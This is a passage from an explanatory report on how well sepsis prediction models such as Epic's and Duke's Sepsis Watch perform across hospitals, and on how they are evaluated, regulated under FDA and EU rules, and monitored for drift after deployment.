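| Cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Median stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

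Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse everywhere, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 0.07 to 0.14. Because the patients and labels were identical, this is a much better comparison than one between the new figures and the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021. Version 2 also depended less on clinicians' suspicions. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

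A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that borrowed Emory's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected. The researchers also chose each threshold after the outcomes were known, which a hospital cannot do when it first turns the model on.

The PPV follows from the sensitivity, the specificity and the incidence *p*:

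PPV = sensitivity · *p* / [sensitivity · *p* + (1 − specificity) · (1 − *p*)]

Of every 10,000 encounters at Michigan, about 410 involve sepsis. The alert catches 60% of these, or 246, and wrongly flags 17% of the other 9,590, or about 1,630. The PPV is therefore 246 / 1,876, or 13%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 6% at a hospital where 1.8% of encounters involve sepsis, and 28% at one where 10% do.

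MetroHealth has a lower sepsis incidence, 1.8%, yet its alert had a PPV of 20% because it wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. Label shift alone would have left the specificity and AUROC unchanged, so the systems must differ in other ways too.

Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when it begins before or soon after arrival than when it develops during a long stay, and that the two university hospitals, Michigan and Oregon, treat more complicated patients. Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model showed a similar pattern in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that this version did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

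Short visits probably also raised the AUROC at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours. Many patients therefore went home the same day, and a model can easily rank such patients below someone with sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained version 2 at nine Massachusetts hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 for all 198,494 encounters, 68% of which were emergency visits that ended without admission. It was 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

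The 60% sensitivity also needs correcting. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of the cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those patients count as missed, the alert caught 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

### Scoring patients and scoring predictions

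Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, or 192 in a two-day stay, so researchers have to decide what counts as one result. They can use only the highest relevant score from each stay (per-patient evaluation) or check whether sepsis followed each score within a set time (per-prediction evaluation).

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 60 hours after arrival, and the model has given a high score every hour from the start. This counts as one success if performance is measured per patient, but as 8 correct alerts and 52 false ones if it is measured per prediction with an eight-hour window.

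Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared per-patient and per-prediction evaluation on 31,951 stays at three Tufts system hospitals around Boston. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, with six false alerts for every correct one, and 0.62 per prediction, with 24 false alerts for every correct one.

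The per-patient method favours the model because it uses knowledge that nobody has during the stay. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignored any earlier false alerts. For patients without sepsis, they took the highest score of the whole stay. These stays were short, with a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alert.

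Other per-prediction AUROCs are higher than 0.62. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. The Tufts hospitals had not tuned the model, which may explain part of the difference, but the calculation method may explain more. Tuttle and colleagues computed an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients at the same point in their stay. The other two teams appear to have pooled all the scores. In a pooled calculation, ranking new arrivals above patients on their third day raises the AUROC, because most sepsis begins early (at Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours).

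Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it first appears. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They point out that an early false alert can hide a later alert that staff need. However, muting removes high scores from the patients the model ranks most at risk, so some fall in AUROC is almost inevitable. A nurse who saw the first alert may also still be watching the patient.

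The better unit depends on what staff do with the alert. In the four-system study, the relevant figure is 4 to 8 alerts for each case of sepsis if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, and 21 to 35 if a nurse must go to the bedside to look for sepsis that will begin within 12 hours.

### One model under three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis, including SEP-1, the basis of Medicare's quality reporting, and the Adult Sepsis Event, a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

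| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | 5.8 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | 1.7 hours |

The patients, hospitals and scores were the same in every row, so the 0.09 difference in AUROC came entirely from the sepsis definition. The gap between the best and worst of the four health systems was only slightly larger, at 0.10. The Adult Sepsis Event may be the hardest to predict because it dates onset earliest, when the model has seen the least data.

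Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for Sepsis-3, the definition they trained the model on. The AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3, but the AUPRC of random scores depends on incidence, which differs among the three definitions. The model's AUPRC was 13 times that of random scores for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and between 5 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event.

### Sepsis Watch at four Ohio emergency departments

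Duke's engineers trained Sepsis Watch on records from 2014 and 2015, and the hospital has used it since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960. The paper's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives several AUROCs for Duke, from 0.83 to 0.943, so performance at Summa was little or no worse. Sepsis Watch had no local tuning, unlike version 2 of Epic's model.

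This was a retrospective test, although the model is in use elsewhere. No nurse in Ohio saw an alert.

The test was easier than most transfers of a model between hospitals because it covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in an emergency department, where Epic's version 2 does best. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. By contrast, the septic shock LSTM that transferred badly between Boston and Amsterdam ranked intensive-care patients, nearly all of whom are very ill.

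The label also helped. Valan and colleagues counted a patient as septic once they had, at the same time, two signs of inflammation (such as fever and a fast heart rate), an order for a blood culture and a sign of organ damage. They used software to apply this rule to the Ohio records, so local billing habits could not affect the labels. The network also receives the vital signs and laboratory results that make up most of the rule, so for a patient who already has a fever, a fast heart rate and a high lactate, it only has to predict whether a doctor will order a culture.

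Valan and colleagues point to Duke's varied training patients, 30% of whom were Black. This variety may have helped, but they tested no network trained on a less varied group. The recurrent design is not an obvious explanation either, because boosted trees performed similarly. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, the network's PPV was 16% to 24% at the four Ohio sites, and Epic's boosted trees achieved 13% to 26% in the four health systems where they were tested, under a different label.

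Raising the alert threshold reduces the share of false alerts but shortens the warning time. At the largest Ohio site, a threshold of 0.1 gave an average warning of 7.1 hours, but only 2.1% of alerts were correct. At a threshold of 0.6, 20% of alerts were correct and the system still caught 84% of cases, with 4.2 hours' warning.

A hospital that installs an unfamiliar sepsis model cannot count on a result like Ohio's. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, pooled 34 studies, most of them retrospective, and found an average AUROC of 0.913. The 95% prediction interval for a comparable model in a new setting was 0.660 to 0.983.

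### Care that changes because of the alert

An alert that prevents sepsis looks like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would develop sepsis if nobody intervened. If early treatment prevents five of those cases, only 15 appear in the records, and the measured PPV is 15% instead of 20%.

The error can also inflate the PPV. Sepsis-3 labels use a culture and a course of antibiotics as evidence of infection. If the alert leads staff to order both for ten more patients whose organs are failing for some other reason, the number of recorded cases rises to 30 and the PPV to 30%, even though the model is no better at recognising sepsis.

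Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this second effect may have inflated their results, but say that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level after version 2 replaced version 1 and that nothing else changed in how staff handled alerts. Stable rates are only partly reassuring, because prevented cases and extra labels could cancel out. Silent tests, in which staff never see the scores, are better evidence. Version 2 ran silently at the Tufts and Massachusetts hospitals, where its per-patient AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.89 were within the range found at the four systems where staff saw its alerts. Feedback from alerts therefore probably did not distort the AUROCs at those four systems much.

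Sepsis alerts could affect the data a hospital uses to retrain a model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's 2020 report on introducing Sepsis Watch, warns that the alert may prompt treatment for patients who would never have developed sepsis. Those patients' records then become training data for the next version. The same may already have happened with Epic's model, since four health systems were sending version 1 alerts before they tuned version 2 on their past records.

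An AUROC can change from one hospital to another because the patients differ, the label captures something different, or staff respond differently to the alert. Observing a live system does not separate these causes. Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by rescoring the same predictions against a different label, as Dutta and colleagues did, and can remove the effect of the alert by running the model without showing its alerts to staff. The remaining change still combines differences in patients with differences in testing and equipment. None of these studies of Epic's model includes a separate, locally built model, so they cannot measure transfer loss.

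### Effects on patients

An alert's usefulness depends on how staff respond to it as well as on its accuracy, because staff may ignore an accurate alert and may treat patients sooner even when an alert performs poorly. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023.

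Version 1 nevertheless did well in a randomised study at MetroHealth's emergency department, described in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for the study's 598 patients. Those whose care team received the alert got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The software also notified a pharmacist automatically, so the benefit reflects the combined effect of the alert and the pharmacist.

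Taj and colleagues found only four eligible studies of learned sepsis alerts in use, two of them randomised. The claims about deaths come from the two that were not randomised. One followed TREWS, an alert from Johns Hopkins University, and compared patients according to whether a clinician had confirmed the alert. Clinicians may confirm more readily when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival. The other followed COMPOSER, a deep learning model at two emergency departments in San Diego. HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* reports that deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative fall of 17%, after the model came into use. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

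A similar comparison from 2026 found an even larger effect for Epic's model. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that 1.21% of inpatients died in the four months after the scores became visible to clinicians, while a model fitted to earlier patients predicted 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than predicted. The effect on deaths is too large to be credible. The reduction equals a third of all hospital deaths, and sepsis is involved in only about a third of hospital deaths, so the alert would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. The four months ran from late August to late December and missed most of the winter, which the earlier period included.

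Existing mortality trends can also make an alert look more effective than it is. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of 718,000 patients at English hospital trusts, found that the odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced sepsis screening tools. But mortality had already been changing, and after adjustment for that trend the reduction was significant at only two of three trusts.

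The largest randomised trial here, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested an alert based on qSOFA, a simple bedside score, rather than a learned model. Five Saudi hospitals introduced the alert on 45 wards in random order, and the trial included 60,055 patients. According to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on, and staff more often tested lactate and ordered fluids. qSOFA was less accurate than a random forest in the emergency-department data that Subbaswamy and colleagues analysed, so a reliable response from staff may matter more than a few hundredths of AUROC.

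Trials of machine learning alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, cites one randomised trial in which patients monitored by such a model had shorter stays and lower mortality, and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

Better compliance with treatment rules does not guarantee better survival either. Clinical Trials Arena reports on a 2026 trial of software that checks records against the SEP-1 treatment steps and gives doctors feedback. Compliance was 82.9% with the software and 70.1% without it, but 30-day mortality did not differ significantly. The trial had 301 patients, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in deaths. Another trial, of a sepsis prediction score, began in February 2026 and should finish collecting its main results in December 2027.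 Its primary outcome, according to the registration on Syfrah, is how soon staff measure a patient's vital signs after a high score.

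## Approval, local testing and monitoring of clinical models

Sepsis alerts perform so differently from one health system to another that a hospital cannot rely on results from elsewhere. Regulators can require a manufacturer to test a model before selling it. The hospital can then test the model on its own patients and keep checking it in use, but US and European rules apply mainly to the manufacturer.

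### Which models count as medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and only some health AI counts as a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. US law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must:

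1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a measuring device;
2. work with medical information, such as individual test results;
3. offer recommendations to a health professional without directing a specific diagnosis or treatment;
4. let the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

ECG models fail the first criterion because FDA treats the waveform as a pattern. Hospital records can also contain patterns, so software that uses hourly heart rates and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration is a device. Vital signs taken at separate visits generally do not form a pattern.

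FDA also counts sepsis alerts as devices, listing software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician. Its main reason is that a clinician who must act at once cannot review the basis for an alert and is more likely to over-rely on it. *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2022) had already reported the same view of sepsis tools.

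FDA treats software that predicts death differently depending on its intended use. It does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant from a patient's clinical characteristics. Software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate care, remains a device. None of the criteria depends on whether the model is a regression, a set of trees or a deep network.

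This guidance is not binding, and FDA may not have reviewed an alert that it considers a device. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### What FDA asks manufacturers to show

FDA's most detailed advice on robustness is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft marked "not for implementation". FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. The consultancy Blue Goat Cyber still described the guidance as a draft in October 2026.

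For natural shift, FDA recommends in the draft that test data generally come from sites that supplied no development data, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that manufacturers report results by subgroup, explain how they chose alert thresholds, and process test data only as the finished product would. That would exclude some data preparation common in retrospective studies, such as standardising each hospital's measurements with averages that a newly installed model would not have.

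Testing at three sites can easily miss a bad result. In the four-system study of Epic's version 2, a manufacturer that had left out Michigan would not have seen how many more false alerts the model raised there.

The draft also covers model evasion, meaning inputs crafted to deceive a model. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists this among the threats the draft names, along with performance drift, but only where someone causes the drift by manipulating the data. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, FDA wants manufacturers to address these threats in applications for "cyber devices", roughly those with software that can connect to the internet.

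Section 524B of the device law imposes binding security duties on cyber devices. FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends ways to meet them, including threat modelling, security testing, authentication and checks on data integrity. Authentication and integrity checks protect a signal on its way to the model, much as the stored hash proposed by Finlayson and colleagues would, but they do not measure how the model responds if an altered signal gets through.

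FDA offers manufacturers a predetermined change control plan for handling changes over time, described in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will develop and validate them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each, but other significant changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

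A plan could, for example, allow the manufacturer to recalibrate a sepsis model each year if the model still catches a stated share of cases in a fixed test set. Such a plan is optional, and it makes repairs quicker but does not by itself detect when a model needs them. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes FDA's advice in the separate draft that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

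### The European requirements and their dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). The Article sets no perturbation budget, required test or minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer would not need a robustness certificate to comply.

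| Problem | United States | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted inputs | Binding security duties for cyber devices; draft advice on model evasion | Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate |
| Faults and errors | Draft advice to describe quality checks on input data | As much resilience as possible |
| New hospitals | Draft advice to test at several sites not used in development | Data suited to the intended geographical and clinical setting (Article 10) |
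| Changes over time | Draft advice on monitoring; optional change plans | Consistent performance throughout the system's life |

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* places medical devices in the second group under Article 6(1) and Section A of Annex I, which includes the EU's medical device regulations. The 2028 date therefore applies to devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage, so a triage system that does not qualify as high-risk through the device rules could face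 the 2027 date.

Medical device manufacturers had hoped for an exemption from the EU AI Act, but machinery received one and medical devices did not, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) had argued that even an August 2028 deadline was unrealistic for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and device law. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) concedes that the AI Act addresses bias and the quality of training data more explicitly, but argues that regulators could have covered many of these concerns with guidance under existing device law. Device law continues to apply in the meantime.

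### Comparing new data with training data

Monitoring starts with a reference, usually the training data or the first months of local use. The software then compares each new batch, such as a week's patients, with that reference. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe a free software library that does this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. For a reference distribution *P*, a new distribution *Q* and their average *M*, the distance is

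√[½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)]

The Jensen-Shannon distance is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose staff measured lactate in 20% of the patients in the training data and now measure it in 40% of patients. The distance is then 0.19. Whether that is large depends on how much ordinary months at the hospital differ from each other, since even two samples from the same patient population rarely match exactly.

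When a model has 100 inputs, the way they vary together can also change. The library therefore compresses the variables into at most three dimensions before comparing them. The result is easy to plot, but the comparison will miss any shift that appears only in the discarded information, and Fernández-Narro and colleagues acknowledge that some information is lost. Simple checks on each variable's range, units and share of missing values remain useful because they can catch a disconnected laboratory feed or a temperature in the wrong unit.

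Many detected shifts do no harm, because the shifted variable hardly affects the prediction or the new patients are easier to classify. A model can also become inaccurate without any detectable shift in its inputs. If a new treatment halves the death rate among patients with the same readings, a mortality model will predict twice the true risk, but comparisons of old and new inputs will show no difference. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for cases in which a model keeps producing predictions without warning after its assumptions no longer hold.

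To find out whether a shift matters, their library trains random forests or boosted trees on each batch and tests them on the others. A large drop in performance between two batches suggests that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed or that the patients have become harder to classify. A deep network in use at the hospital may depend on different variables from these stand-in models, so the hospital needs to test that network as well.

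In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 inpatients at seven Toronto hospitals to study how a model that predicts in-hospital death could be monitored after deployment. Their shift detector, which did not need patient outcomes, found shifts linked to demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests. Updating the model when the detector raised an alarm improved its performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. This supports using alarms to decide when to update, but the records were historical, so the study could not test how quickly a hospital would respond.

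### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

A hospital may wait days to label a sepsis case and a month or more to learn which patients have died. Until then, it can estimate a model's performance in two ways.

The simpler method estimates PPV from the model's predicted probabilities. If these are well calibrated, the expected number of correct alerts is the sum of the predicted risks of the flagged patients. For 200 alerts with an average predicted risk of 25%, the hospital would expect 50 to be correct. If only 26 are, the PPV is 13% rather than the estimated 25%. The method therefore works only while the model remains well calibrated, which is one of the things a hospital wants to check.

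Importance weighting instead reuses old patients whose outcomes are known. It gives each one a weight equal to how common such patients are now, divided by how common they were before:

estimated loss = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) · Loss(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *w*(*x*) = *P*new(*x*) / *P*old(*x*)

Suppose a model is wrong for 15% of patients over 80 and 5% of younger ones. If the share of patients over 80 rises from 20% to 50%, the estimated error rate rises from 7% to 10%. This estimate is correct if the error rate within each age group has not changed. The method cannot estimate error rates for kinds of patients who are missing from the old records.

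Both methods fail when P(Y|X) changes. When the troponin assay changed in the earlier example, importance weighting would still have estimated the old error rate. A hospital therefore needs real outcomes, even if it can quickly check only a random sample of recent patients. The sample should include patients who triggered no alert, because otherwise the hospital cannot count missed cases.

### Setting an alarm and responding to it

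Setting an alarm on every variable soon becomes a nuisance. If the software tests 100 variables each week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it will raise about five alarms a week when nothing has changed. Alarms on model performance are fewer and easier to interpret, but they need enough cases to detect a change.

A hospital whose sepsis alert caught 60% of cases at installation might investigate any month in which the share falls more than two standard errors below that. With 50 cases a month, the limit would be about 46%, and a drop in the true share to 50% would prompt an investigation in only about one month in three. The University of Michigan had 1,345 eligible sepsis cases in the four months that Wong and colleagues studied, or about 336 a month. At that volume, the limit would be about 55%, and the same drop would prompt an investigation in about 95% of months. A small hospital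 can combine several months or add up small shortfalls over time, but it will then take longer to notice a sudden failure.

What to do next depends on the cause:

1. **Check the data feed.** A missing laboratory result or a changed unit calls for a repair to the software, not a new model.
2. **Recalibrate** if the model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low. The hospital may also need to change the alert threshold.
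3. **Retrain** if the ranking itself has deteriorated and there are enough recent patients with outcomes, then test the new version silently before staff see its alerts.
4. **Withdraw the model** if it may be doing harm and no quick repair is available, as Michigan did with Epic's version 1 in April 2020.

A hospital that buys its model may be unable to do the middle two steps itself. In that case, the manufacturer's change control plan determines how soon the hospital can get a repaired model.

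### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also withhold a prediction for an individual patient and pass the case to a clinician. One rule abstains when the predicted risk is near the middle of the range. Another measures how far a patient's inputs lie from the training data and abstains beyond a set distance. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

where μ holds the averages of the training data and Σ describes how the variables vary together. A high heart rate with a high temperature may then count as familiar, while the same heart rate with a very low temperature may not.

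An intermediate predicted risk is a poor sign that an input is unfamiliar to the model. Suppose a logistic model gives a score of −3 at a temperature of 37 °C, a risk of about 5%, and adds 0.5 for each further degree. If the record gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 98.6, the score becomes 27.8 and the risk nearly 100%. The first rule would accept this prediction as certain, but the distance rule would reject it, as would a simple range check.

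A rule that withholds predictions for inputs too far from the training data cannot detect when familiar readings come to imply a different outcome. An attacker who knows the rule can also search for a damaging input within the allowed distance. Patients from groups that were rare in training will receive fewer predictions, even if the model would have been right about them.

Withholding predictions can also make results look better than they are. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and the software withholds predictions for 100 patients, 30 of whom are septic. A model that is right about all the other 900 still catches only half the sepsis cases. Epic's advice to ignore some first-hour scores has a similar effect. Hospitals should therefore count withheld predictions. Staff also need to see when the software has given no answer, because they could mistake a missing score for low risk.

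A milder option is to show the prediction with a warning. For software whose developer seeks exemption from the device rules, FDA recommends showing clinicians any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The same display would help with a sepsis alert, although a nurse may not have time to use it.

### Central approval and local validation

Many hospitals do not test the models they use. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used AI or predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and a "test" could mean anything from one comparison before installation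 to continuous monitoring, so the share that would notice a gradual decline in a model's performance is probably lower.

Wong and colleagues call for local validation of Epic's version 2 because its performance varied so much between health systems. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Their case is strongest for thresholds and calibration. The four health systems needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases, and no central test could have determined the right threshold for a fifth system.

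The case for central approval is that most hospitals lack the access and resources to test models thoroughly themselves. FDA's draft and the AI Act both place most of the burden on the manufacturer, which has the model's weights, its training data and the means to test at several sites. Few hospitals could run a white-box attack on a model they have bought. Hundreds of hospitals should not each have to discover that a model uses antibiotics as an input or learned from billing codes, as version 1 of Epic's model did, when one competent reviewer could find both problems before anyone installs the software.

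Small hospitals would also struggle to test models reliably. With 50 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to show whether the model works well there. Requiring local validation before use could therefore keep models out of the hospitals with the fewest specialists, or lead to uninformative tests.

Some central testing is still necessary, because local records contain few examples of attacks, rare faults or unfamiliar patients. Each hospital also needs a silent trial, because approval comes before anyone knows how its staff take measurements, treat patients and record data. Article 26 of the AI Act will require hospitals to monitor high-risk systems according to the manufacturer's instructions. The quality of local monitoring in Europe will therefore depend partly on whether manufacturers specify which outcomes to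 collect, how many cases to wait for and how large a fall in performance should lead a hospital to stop using the model.
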